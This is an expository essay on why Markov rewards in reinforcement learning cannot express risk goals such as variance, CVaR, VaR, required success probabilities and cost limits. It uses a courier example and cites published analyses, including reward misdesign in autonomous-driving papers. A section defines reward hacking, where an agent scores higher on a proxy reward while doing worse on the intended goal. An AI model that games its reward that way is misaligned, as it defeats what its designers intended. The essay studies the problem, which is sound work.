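# Risk limits and probability targets that expected reward cannot express

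## Rewards, returns and the risk goals people have in mind

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high total of numerical rewards. Engineers use it in robotics, finance, stock control and the training of language models. In its standard form, the agent maximises the average total over many attempts. The people who use it often care about more than the average. A hospital may accept slightly worse results overall if that makes catastrophes rarer, and a delivery firm may have promised its customers that 95 parcels in 100 will arrive on time. Such risk goals depend on the spread or the tail of the results, or on a required probability, and two policies with the same average can differ widely on all of these. For mathematical reasons, designers cannot write most risk goals into the rewards themselves.

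### A courier with two routes

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. For example, a robot courier at its depot can take the main road, which earns 2 for the first leg and 3 for the second, or head for an old bridge, which earns 0 for setting out. Half of the time the bridge is open, and crossing it earns 11. Otherwise it is closed, and the robot goes home and earns 0. The states are the depot, the halfway point on the road, the open bridge and the closed bridge.

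A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is memoryless if it depends only on the current state. "Always take the road" and "always take the bridge" are memoryless policies, and so is "toss a coin at the depot".

The rewards in this example are Markov, meaning that each depends only on the current state and action. Crossing the open bridge earns 11 regardless of what the robot did or earned earlier in the day. A reward that dropped from 11 to 6 once the robot had earned 10 would not be Markov unless the state included the robot's total earnings so far.

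One run from the depot to the finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it. Designers often add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Without discounting (γ = 1), the road returns 5 in every episode, and the bridge returns 11 or 0. The expected return of a policy is its average return over all the episodes it might produce, so it is 5 for the road and 5.5 for the bridge. An agent that maximises expected return chooses the bridge. At γ = 0.9 the bridge is still ahead, by 4.95 to 4.7. Below γ = 0.8 the road has the higher expected return, but only because its first reward of 2 comes a step earlier. The same discount would equally favour a gamble whose reward came early, so the switch to the road doesn't reflect caution.

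### Measuring risk

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of choosing between a certain payoff of 5 and an even chance of 11 or 0, where someone might sensibly take the 5 although its average is lower. There are several ways to express that preference as a number, and they do not always agree. All figures below are for undiscounted returns.

Variance is the average squared distance of the return from its mean. The road has variance 0. Both outcomes of the bridge lie 5.5 from the mean, so its variance is 5.5², or 30.25. Returns above the mean raise variance as much as returns equally far below it. For example, a policy that earned 5 or 16 with equal chance would never do worse than the road, yet its variance would also be 30.25.

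The threshold probability is the probability that the return reaches a stated level, or that a stated event happens. For a level of 5, it is 1 on the road and 0.5 over the bridge. For a level of 6, it is 0 on the road and 0.5 over the bridge, so a courier who owes 6 by nightfall should take the bridge.

Value at risk (VaR) fixes a share α of episodes, say the worst tenth, and gives the return at the edge of that share. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the smallest x for which the probability of a return of x or less is at least α. The paper illustrates the link between VaR and threshold probability with a farmer who fears a poor harvest. The chance that the yield falls below 2 tons is a threshold probability, while the yield the farmer can count on with 90% confidence is a VaR with α = 0.1.

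Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result within the worst share α of outcomes, while VaR is only the result at the edge of that share. Formally, CVaR is the average of VaR over all levels from 0 to α.

| Measure | Road: always 5 | Bridge: 11 or 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 5 | 5.5 |
| Variance | 0 | 30.25 |
| Probability of at least 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability of at least 6 | 0 | 0.5 |
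| VaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| VaR, α = 0.6 | 5 | 11 |
| CVaR, α = 0.6 | 5 | 1.83 |

At α = 0.1, the bridge's VaR and CVaR are both 0, because the worst tenth of its episodes all return 0. At α = 0.6, the worst episodes include the 50% that return 0 and another 10% that return 11. The highest return in that group is 11, so by VaR the bridge looks far better than the road. The group's average is (0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 11) / 0.6, about 1.83, so by CVaR the bridge still looks much worse. As α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the average over all episodes, but the bridge has a higher CVaR than the road only when α exceeds 11/12.

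The difference between VaR and CVaR matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a policy returns 5 in 96% of episodes and −100 in the other 4%. Its VaR at α = 0.05 is 5, the same as the safe road's, because disasters occur in less than 5% of episodes. Its CVaR at the same level is −79.

The literature uses α in two ways. Here it is always the share of episodes counted as worst, meaning those with the lowest returns or the highest costs. A limit of 20 on the CVaR of cost at α = 0.05 therefore means that the 5% of episodes with the highest costs may have an average cost of at most 20. Finance texts often count from the other end and call the same level 95%. Marthe and colleagues point out that the choice does not affect the theory, since swapping returns for losses turns one version into the other.

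The best policy by these measures also differs from the best policy on average in problems less artificial than the courier's. Marthe and colleagues computed policies for a small shop that holds up to ten units of one product, faces random demand and can reorder at each of ten steps. The policy with the highest expected profit had a 0.57% chance of finishing at or below half its own mean profit. The best policy for that threshold, which accounts for the profit so far, cut the chance to 0.08%. With the threshold at a quarter of the mean, the chance under the policy with the highest expected profit was more than 100 times the chance under the best policy for that threshold.

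### What it means for a reward to express a task

Doubling every reward in the courier's world gives the agent no reason to act differently, so a single reward has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore treats rewards as a kind of notation, whose meaning is the preference over policies that they induce. A reward then expresses a task if it induces the right preference, and researchers have used weaker and stronger definitions of "right".

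In the weakest sense, a reward function expresses a goal if it makes one desired policy optimal. This is easy to arrange for any memoryless policy that makes no random choices. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) do it with a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action the desired policy would take, and −1 otherwise. A designer who wants the courier to take the road can reward it for choosing the road. But the designer must already know the right action in every state, and finding that out is usually the reason for training an agent.

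A more flexible version starts from a set of acceptable policies, all of which should score higher than any policy outside the set. For a promise to deliver 95 parcels in 100 on time, the acceptable policies are those that keep the promise. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, distinguish two ways a reward can meet this requirement. Either the acceptable policies all tie for first place, or their scores may differ as long as each scores higher than every unacceptable policy.

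The choice between these conditions matters. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and can work carefully or fast in each, and its owner accepts anything except fast work in both. If careful–careful must tie with careful–fast, the choice in the second room cannot affect the return. If careful–careful must also tie with fast–careful, the choice in the first room cannot affect it either. Fast–fast then ties with the other three, so the reward fails to distinguish it from the acceptable policies. If ties are not required, giving slightly less reward for fast work in each room puts fast–fast last. Abel and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the looser condition covers tasks that the stricter one does not.

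The strongest version requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, from best to worst. Skalse and Abate adopt it because training seldom finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, such as most robotics problems. The designer usually ends up with a suboptimal policy, and only a correct ranking ensures that a policy with a higher score is a better one.

The +1/−1 recipe can score a disastrous policy above a harmless one. Suppose the courier's route contains ten decisions. A policy that gets the first nine right and drives off the quay at the tenth scores 9 − 1 = 8, while a policy that takes five harmless detours scores 5 − 5 = 0. The optimal policy scores 10 and behaves exactly as desired, but training that stops just short of it may produce the policy that drives off the quay. Abel and colleagues make a similar point about a textbook grid world with a goal square and a fire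 square. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is any worse than standing still.

A reward that reproduces a full ranking of policies is more than most designers need, because few care which of two very bad policies comes last. Even when no reward reproduces the whole ranking, some reward may still have the right optimal policy, so impossibility results about rankings are weaker evidence of a practical problem than results about optimal policies. But some risk goals fail even the weakest test. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives a case with a penalty on variance in which no Markov reward has the right optimal policy.

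### The reward hypothesis and its proxies

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, claimed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is reward. This claim, known as the reward hypothesis, underlies the standard practice.

Researchers disagree about whether risk goals fit the reward hypothesis. A 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues proposed reward maximisation as a sufficient basis for intelligence and listed risk-averse utilities among the things a scalar reward can represent. Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, quote the passage and dispute the general position. Some of the disagreement depends on what counts as a reward. If the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, a designer can assign a utility to each history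 and set the reward at each step to the change in that utility. Bowling and colleagues note that this makes the hypothesis trivially true for anyone whose preferences satisfy the classical axioms of expected utility. The construction does not work in general for a Markov reward, the kind that standard algorithms assume.

A designer who cannot state the intended goal as a reward has to train the agent on something else. That substitute is a proxy. Exploitation is behaviour that scores better on the proxy and worse on the intended goal. (Elsewhere in reinforcement learning the word means making use of what the agent already knows, as opposed to exploring; that sense plays no part here.)

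*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea precisely for pairs of reward functions. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the first has the higher expected return on the proxy and the second has the higher expected return on the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is lower. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it still omits the kitchen. The definition does not assume that training reaches the proxy's optimum, since any step that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return is enough.

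Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think that standard is too strict because almost every proxy fails it. They start with a proxy that tracks the true reward reasonably well under some reference policy, such as current practice, and call it reward hacking only if the proxy's best policy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. Their definition is closer to what an operator would notice, but the one from Skalse and colleagues also catches damage partway through training.

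Both definitions compare one reward with another, but the same comparisons work when the intended goal is a risk goal. Suppose the delivery firm wants the highest possible CVaR at α = 0.1 but trains its courier on expected return. Switching from the road to the bridge raises this proxy from 5 to 5.5 and lowers the CVaR from 5 to 0. If the firm's couriers used the road before, the trained robot is also worse than current practice. The loss comes from averaging the rewards, and correcting individual payments would not help because each reward accurately records what the robot earned.

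## Why a Markov reward cannot state most risk goals

For most risk goals, such as those based on variance or CVaR, no Markov reward will make a standard agent pursue the goal. A designer who sees the courier switch to the bridge therefore usually can't make it act on such a goal by choosing rewards that differ from what it earns. Two small examples show why: one in which a coin chooses between two policies, and another in which the right choice depends on what the agent has already earned.

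### Letting a coin choose the policy

Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode and follows policy A on heads and policy B on tails. Half of its episodes then come from A and half from B. If J stands for expected return, it follows for any reward that

J(mixture) = ½ J(A) + ½ J(B)

So if A and B have the same expected return, the mixture has it too.

Variance does not follow this rule. If A returns 0 in every episode and B returns 10 in every episode, both have a variance of 0. The mixture returns 0 half of the time and 10 the other half, so every outcome is 5 from the mean and the variance is 25. An owner who prefers low variance ranks A and B equally and the mixture below both. No reward can rank policies this way, because it would have to give A and B the same expected return, and the mixture would then tie with them.

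CVaR fails in the same way. At α = 0.1, a policy that always returns 0 and a gamble that returns −10 in 5% of episodes and +10 in the rest both have a CVaR of 0, because half of the gamble's worst tenth is −10 and half is +10. An even mixture of the two returns −10 in only 2.5% of episodes, but the rest of its worst tenth, 7.5% of episodes, returns 0 instead of +10. Its CVaR is (0.025 × −10 + 0.075 × 0) / 0.1, or −2.5. No expected return can rank two policies equally and their mixture below them.

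These mixtures are ordinary policies. If A and B differ only at the depot, a courier can follow the mixture without memory by tossing its coin there.

The argument also applies to rewards that aren't Markov. Even if a designer scored each complete episode using everything that happened in it, the average score for a fair coin flip between two options would still be halfway between the two options' averages. Giving the agent a better memory or a richer description of the world therefore doesn't help express a goal about variance or CVaR.

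When two policies are mixed, the probability of reaching the threshold is the weighted average of their individual probabilities. If policy A succeeds in 60% of episodes and policy B in 80%, an equal mixture succeeds in 70%. This goal is difficult to express as a Markov reward because success can depend on earlier events that the current state does not record.

### When the right choice depends on the past

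Suppose the courier starts the day with an errand that pays 0 or 5 with equal chance. Either way, it ends up at the depot and faces the same choice as before, between the road, which pays a sure 5, and the bridge, which pays 11 or 0. It owes 10 by nightfall, so its goal is to maximize the probability of earning at least 10 in total.

| Errand paid | Chance of reaching 10 by road | Chance of reaching 10 by bridge |
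|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The courier should take the bridge if the errand paid nothing and the road if it paid 5. This policy succeeds with probability ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 1 = 0.75.

A memoryless courier sees only that it is at the depot, so it takes the bridge with some fixed probability q, whatever the errand paid. Its chance of success is ½ × 0.5q + ½ × (1 − q + 0.5q). The terms in q cancel, so every memoryless policy, random or not, succeeds half of the time.

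No Markov reward makes the 0.75 policy the only optimal one. Let x be the expected reward for taking the road from the depot and y the expected reward for taking the bridge. Neither can depend on the errand, because the depot is the same state in both cases. The 0.75 policy uses each route half of the time, so it collects ½x + ½y on average. If x and y differ, always taking the route with the higher expected reward collects more. The 0.75 policy can therefore be optimal only if x equals y, and then every policy ties with it, including the one that takes the road after a 0 and the bridge after a 5, which reaches 10 only a quarter of the time.

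The same policy with memory also has the highest CVaR in this problem at α = 0.9. Its CVaR is 7.39, compared with 7.22 for the best memoryless policy, which is to always take the road.

Bowling and colleagues build their variance example on the same pattern. An agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its objective is the mean total reward minus λ times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. This second strategy is better when λ is above 2, but only an agent that remembers the first reward can follow it.

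At least in finite problems like these, some memoryless policy always maximizes expected return under a Markov reward. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh trace this to a property they call memorylessness, which means that the past never changes which of two futures is better. For a person who needs 10 by nightfall, the past can change which future is better, and there is nothing odd about such preferences.

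### Bending the return

Economists usually describe caution with a concave utility function, which rises more and more slowly as the payoff grows. With the square root, for example, a sure 5 has a utility of 2.24 and an even chance of 11 or 0 has an expected utility of 1.66, so the road is the better choice. A designer might hope to find a second reward whose return is the square root, or some other concave function, of the original return.

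Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. Their theorem concerns trajectories, which are infinite sequences of state–action pairs. Take two Markov rewards with returns G₁ and G₂ and the same discount factor γ of at least 0.5. If both returns rank all trajectories in the same order, then

G₁ = b · G₂ + a, with b > 0

The second return can only be a shifted and rescaled copy of the first, so it leads to the same choices. The theorem means that a Markov reward cannot express the standard families of cautious utility functions: exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic.

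The proof starts by counting how often each state–action pair occurs in a trajectory, weighting an occurrence at step t by γᵗ. The return is the sum of each pair's reward times its count, and the counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ).

Let γ = 0.5, so that the counts add up to 2, and suppose three actions in a single state give rewards of 0, 4 and 10. Repeating the middle action forever gives a return of 8. Some sequence of the other two actions also gives a return of 8. It needs a count of 0.8 for the action with reward 10, and since the steps have weights 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, the binary expansion of 0.8 gives the steps at which to choose that action. These two trajectories tie under the first reward function. Any second reward function that ranks trajectories in the same order must also tie them, so its reward for the middle action must also lie four-tenths of the way from its lowest reward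 to its highest. The same reasoning fixes every other reward in a larger problem, which makes the second reward function a shifted and rescaled copy of the first. Skalse and Abate give a geometric version of this last step.

The condition on the discount ensures that an action's discounted count can take every value between 0 and its maximum. At γ = 0.4, an action chosen at the first step has a count of at least 1, and an action avoided at the first step has a count of at most 0.67, so no trajectory gives a count of 0.8. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs this exact condition, but it does need some lower limit on γ. At γ = 0.1, the first step where two trajectories differ can outweigh everything after it. Rewards of 0, 0.4 and 1 then rank all trajectories in the same order as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, although neither return is a rescaled copy of the other. The condition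 hardly matters in practice, where γ is typically 0.9 or more.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, most of which can't occur in a given environment. If only the possible sequences count, the theorem has exceptions. The clearest is a tree-shaped environment, in which only one path leads to each state and nothing more happens once the agent reaches the end of a branch. Each state then reveals the whole history, so a designer can choose rewards that transform the return in any way. The courier's original choice, without the errand, is such a tree. A reward of 2.24 at the end of the road, 3.32 for crossing the open bridge, and zero for every other step makes a standard agent maximise the expected square root of its earnings.

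Skalse and Abate give two reasons for not relying on this. The designer has to know the environment in detail, which reinforcement learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and the reward may produce different behaviour in another environment. For example, if the courier does two road jobs in a day, the square roots of the two payments add up to 4.47, but the square root of the day's earnings of 10 is only 3.16. Everything in the errand example can happen, so impossible trajectories are not the source of the problem.

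The theorem concerns the ranking of outcomes. A Markov reward can express more goals when the designer cares only about the best policy, as the +1/−1 recipe shows. Skalse and Abate also identify which sets of policies a reward can make exactly the optimal ones. Such a set must consist of all the policies that keep to a list of allowed actions for each state, including those that choose among the allowed actions at random. No reward can therefore make "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy. The same problem arises when an agent can best meet a limit on cost or failure by randomising.

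Skalse and Abate prove a related result for goals that rank policies by several expected returns, such as profit and cost. A single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the separate rewards does. No weighted sum reproduces the ranking for "earn as much as possible while keeping the expected cost within budget", except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the budget or none can.

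### Testing whether a reward exists

A Markov reward also cannot express some goals unrelated to risk. Abel and colleagues consider three types of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each type, they find a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. The agent may choose any direction, but the right move in one square depends on its moves in all the others.

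Their simplest example works for the robot that alternates between two rooms. Suppose its owner now wants careful work in exactly one of them. The robot's return is a contribution from the first room plus a contribution from the second, so

J(careful, fast) + J(fast, careful) = J(careful, careful) + J(fast, fast)

If both policies on the left scored higher than both on the right, the two sides could not be equal. So no reward scores every acceptable policy above all the others, even if the acceptable ones are allowed to differ in score.

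This result shows that such tasks exist, but not that every environment has one. In an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest always works. Abel and Ho therefore overstate the result when they claim, in an informal version, that every finite environment contains a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward expresses.

Abel and colleagues also provide a test that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies that should all tie for first place, it works as follows:

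1. For each acceptable policy, compute how often it is expected to use each action in each state, with later steps discounted.
2. Do the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
3. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have the same expected return, and each of their unacceptable neighbours to score lower by at least some margin.
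4. Find the rewards that make this margin as large as possible.

Expected return is a sum of rewards times expected counts, so these requirements are linear in the rewards and a standard linear program solves the problem efficiently. If the largest margin is positive, the solution is a suitable reward, and if it is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Checking only the neighbours is enough because any policy can be improved to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without the score ever falling. The optimal policy must be acceptable, so a chain of improvements that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through a neighbour. That neighbour scores at least as high as the starting policy and lower than every acceptable policy, so the starting policy also scores lower than every acceptable policy.

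A Markov reward can express some cautious behaviour. Abel and colleagues tried the test on the grid world with a goal square and a fire square, where the robot slips sideways in 35% of its moves. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious. Under these policies, when the robot is next to the fire, it steers at a right angle to the direction it needs to go and relies on slips to make progress. The program found a reward for this pair, and a standard learning algorithm, Q-learning, quickly learned one of the two policies from it. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm learned slightly different behaviour. But the designers had to know the right policies in advance, as with the +1/−1 recipe.

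For risk goals, a positive result from the test can mislead, because the test compares only memoryless policies that make no random choices. After the errand, the courier has just two of these, "always road" and "always bridge", and both reach 10 half of the time. A reward of zero for everything expresses that tie, so the task passes, but this reward gives the agent no reason to find the 0.75 policy. Ranking the constant 0 and the constant 10 by variance also passes, because the test leaves out their mixture. A negative result is more informative, because if no reward fits these policies, none will fit a larger set that includes them.

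Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These shares are weak evidence of how often a real designer will run into the problem, because the tasks people want done are not random sets of policies.

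Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer who finds a good reward in a simulator may therefore need a different one in the real world, even if the task stays the same.

### Other ways to state an objective

Other kinds of objective might express risk goals that a Markov reward can't. Subramani, Williams and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They count one as more expressive than another if it can produce every ranking of memoryless policies that the other can, in every environment, and some that the other can't.

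For risk goals, the main question is whether the designer applies a function to the return before or after averaging. Applying it before gives the expected utility of the return, as with the square root above. Subramani and colleagues prove that expected utility can express as much as assigning an arbitrary number to every trajectory. Their proof gives each trajectory a different return, then maps each return to the desired number. They acknowledge that a computer could not use this construction directly, because it requires unlimited precision.

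An expected utility over trajectories still can't express a required probability. Suppose a firm demands success in at least 95% of episodes and gives no credit for more. If a policy that always succeeds is mixed with one that always fails, expected utility changes linearly as the share of the successful policy rises from 0 to 1. The firm's ranking needs a score that is flat from 0.95 to 1 and lower below 0.95, so it can't be linear. Applying a function after the average solves this, because the probability of success can be computed first and then scored 1 if it is at least 0.95 and 0 otherwise. Subramani and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 to prove that this approach can express rankings that no utility over trajectories can.

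The task is easier if the firm only wants to rank acceptable policies above unacceptable ones. A reward of 1 for each success does that, provided the state records whether the agent has succeeded. But this reward also ranks a 99% success rate above a 96% one, so the agent has a reason to pursue more reliability than the firm asked for.

Variance and CVaR depend on the whole distribution of returns, so they need an objective that can use all of it. Subramani and colleagues show that, for memoryless policies, such an objective is as expressive as an arbitrary function of many expected returns. The construction may need a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 400 rewards for 10 states and 4 actions. They suspect that none of the most expressive objectives is practical to optimise in general, though they did not study this. Their comparison also leaves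 out policies with memory. When these are included, all the negative results (that one objective can't express what another can) still hold, but some of the positive results do not.

### Which axiom each risk goal breaks

Defenders of the reward hypothesis can reply that the goals in these examples are strange, and that a reward suffices for anyone with sensible preferences. Bowling and colleagues make this claim precise. They consider preferences between histories, including gambles over histories, and prove that a Markov reward with a discount that may vary from step to step represents those preferences exactly when five axioms hold.

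- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, it remains so when a coin toss may replace either of them with the same third option C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
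- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a number from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step but not on the histories.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical theory of utility. They guarantee a utility for each complete history, and the fifth makes it possible to split this utility into rewards for single steps.

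The courier who owes 10 breaks only the fifth axiom. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the road is worth 0 and the bridge 0.5, so the road's value minus the bridge's is −0.5. If an errand that pays 5 comes before either route, the road is worth 1 and the bridge is still worth 0.5, so the difference becomes +0.5. The multiplier would have to be −1, which the axiom does not allow.

Variance and CVaR break independence. A constant 0 and a constant 10 are equally good by variance, because both have a variance of 0. If each is replaced with a constant 0 on a fair coin flip, the first still has a variance of 0, but the second becomes a gamble with a variance of 25. VaR also breaks continuity. At α = 0.1, any gamble between a sure 10 and a sure 0 has a VaR of 10 or 0, so none is exactly as good as a sure 5.

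Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on average cost breaks independence and continuity. A simplified version of their example has two histories. A rash history earns 1 and has a safety score of −1, and a safe history earns 0 and has a safety score of +1. The goal is to earn as much as possible while keeping the average safety score at 0 or above. An even mix of rash and safe meets the limit, so it beats pure rash, which doesn't. Now let a fair coin replace either option with the safe history. The even mix becomes one-quarter rash and earns 0.25. Pure rash becomes half rash, which now meets the limit and earns 0.5, so the order has reversed. Continuity fails because the even mix is better than pure safe, which is better than pure rash, but adding even a little more rash to the even mix breaks the limit. No gamble between the best and the worst option ties with the one in between. (The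 paper's own continuity example treats as a violation a history that in fact meets the limit, but this is easy to correct.)

| Goal | Axioms it breaks | Can a reward that depends on the whole history reproduce the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of reaching a level | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
| Highest expected utility, such as the square root | Temporal γ-indifference | Yes |
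| At least 95% success, no credit for more | Independence | No |
| Lowest variance | Independence, temporal γ-indifference | No |
| Highest CVaR | Independence, temporal γ-indifference | No |
| Highest VaR | Independence, continuity, temporal γ-indifference | No |
| Highest profit within an average-cost limit | Independence, continuity | No |

Exponential utility is a special case, because past earnings never change which gamble it favours.

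### Is the state description at fault?

One defence of reward is that the errand example uses the wrong state, because it leaves out how much the courier has, and a courier who owes 10 by nightfall needs to know that. If we split the depot into "depot with 0" and "depot with 5" and keep track of the total until nightfall, a reward of 1 for finishing with at least 10 makes expected return equal to the probability of success. Expected return then ranks the 0.75 policy first and all the others in the right order.

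Both sides accept this repair in principle. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state, and Bowling and colleagues let the designer compute rewards from observations that the agent doesn't have. Abel and colleagues agree that their tasks are impossible to express only under the Markov restriction, but defend it because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that an agent may be unable to learn from rewards that depend on them. Adding a running total to the state often makes learning only a little harder, but adding an arbitrary history can make it impractical.

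Enlarging the state does not let a reward reproduce the full ranking of policies when a goal breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem in their variance-penalty example to the fifth axiom and conclude that a larger state overcomes it. Their conclusion holds only for the best policy, which a reward can single out once the state includes the first payment. With λ = 3, the score is the mean minus three times the variance. A sure 10 beats a sure 0, so independence requires a coin toss between 10 and 0 to beat a sure 0 too. But the toss has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so it scores 5 − 75 = −70 and ranks below the sure 0. This ranking violates independence regardless of what information is added to the state.

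A defender can still argue that nobody should break independence. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh support the axiom with the example of a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. If it shows heads, you get C whatever you chose. If it shows tails, you get whichever of A or B you chose, and you prefer A. Choosing A therefore seems right before you look, too. Subramani and colleagues add that when only finitely many trajectories are possible, any ranking that a utility over trajectories can't express must break independence or continuity. They wonder whether more expressive objectives gain much if those axioms are reasonable.

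The argument is convincing for someone who faces a single gamble and cares only about its outcome, but less so for an operator responsible for many episodes. For example, a factory's batch of bolts is fine if every bolt measures 10 mm or every bolt measures 12 mm, but useless if it contains half of each. The owner has a sensible reason to dislike setting each bolt's size by coin toss, because the bolts' value depends on the whole batch. A defender of reward can answer that the batch is then the real outcome and should count as one episode with its own utility. This restores independence, but the agent now receives its reward only after a whole batch, which makes it harder to learn which actions were responsible. The firm that promised 95 deliveries in 100 has the same problem.

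The reward hypothesis can therefore hold in these examples if the designer can redefine states and episodes. It fails for most risk goals when the states, episodes and Markov rewards are the ones a standard algorithm receives. This doesn't rule out learning such goals, and Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms that already optimise some of them directly. But Markov rewards have a computational advantage. As Abel and Ho note, they suit dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time and underlies many of the field's planning and learning methods.

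## How a penalty becomes a price the agent will pay

Designers who want fewer failures usually subtract a penalty from the reward each time one occurs. Suppose the courier's owner wants it to come home empty-handed in at most 5% of episodes, and each morning's forecast gives the chance f that the bridge is closed. With a penalty weight of w, the bridge has an expected return of 11(1 − f) − wf, while the road still returns 5. The two are equal when

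f = 6 / (11 + w)

A penalty of 109 puts this break-even point at exactly 5%, so the courier heads for the bridge only when the chance of failure is within the owner's limit. If customers start to pay 22 for a crossing instead of 11, the break-even point rises to 17 / (22 + 109), or about 13%. The courier will then head for the bridge even when the chance of failure is 12.5%, although the owner's limit is still 5%.

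A limit caps the failure rate no matter how much the agent could gain by exceeding it. A penalty only subtracts reward for each failure, so the agent accepts any risk whose expected gain exceeds its expected penalty. Multiplying the penalty by ten cuts the risk the agent will take for a given gain to about a tenth, but a large enough gain still justifies any risk. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving systems use a hand-set collision penalty whose meaning depends heavily on the size of the other rewards. The courier's owner could recalculate w whenever prices change, but for some required success probabilities, no penalty weight works.

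### The break-even failure rate

A designer can find out what price a reward sets by comparing action with doing nothing. Let G be the return of an episode that ends in success, in failure, or with the agent idle throughout. An agent that acts and fails with probability f has an expected return of (1 − f) · G(success) + f · G(failure). Setting this equal to G(idle) gives the indifference point:

f* = (G(success) − G(idle)) / (G(success) − G(failure))

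Acting has a higher expected return than staying idle if the agent fails less often than f*, and a lower one if it fails more often. When failing returns more than staying idle, f* is above 1, so even an agent that is certain to fail has a reason to act.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applies this calculation to published research. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for driving and chose 10 for close study, asking their researchers for details missing from the papers. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the returns of three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

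Seven of the nine rewards gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. One of them was used to train CIRL in a driving simulator. Every tenth of a second, it gave the car a reward equal to its speed in km/h, and it subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car makes up that penalty in less than 0.2 seconds. Even with a further penalty of 1,000 for a second spent in the opposite lane, crashing halfway through a 1 km trip returned 16,900.

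Under the other two rewards, the crash scored only slightly lower than staying parked. One was for crossing intersections where other traffic may be hidden, and the other was for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Success | Crash halfway | Parked | Break-even failure rate | Km per collision at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL | 36,000 | 16,900 | 0 | none, a certain crash beats parking | – |
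| Intersections | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 16.5% | 0.11 |
| LeTS-Drive | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 | 3.8% | 1.02 |

The last column makes the rewards comparable with human driving. At a failure rate of f, the car makes (1 − f)/f successful trips for each crash, plus half a trip before the crash itself, so

km per collision = ((1 − f)/f + 0.5) × trip length

For the intersections, where a trip is only about 20 metres long, that comes to five successful crossings per crash and 0.11 km. (Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for LeTS-Drive, but this is a slip. Their own formula gives −2,342, which fits the 1.02 km they report.)

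As a human benchmark, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported collisions among American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group with the fewest kilometres per collision, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk driver of that age. None of the nine rewards required driving as safe as the drunk teenager's. The strictest, LeTS-Drive's, still favoured driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the teenager, who would have a collision roughly every 2,000 km.

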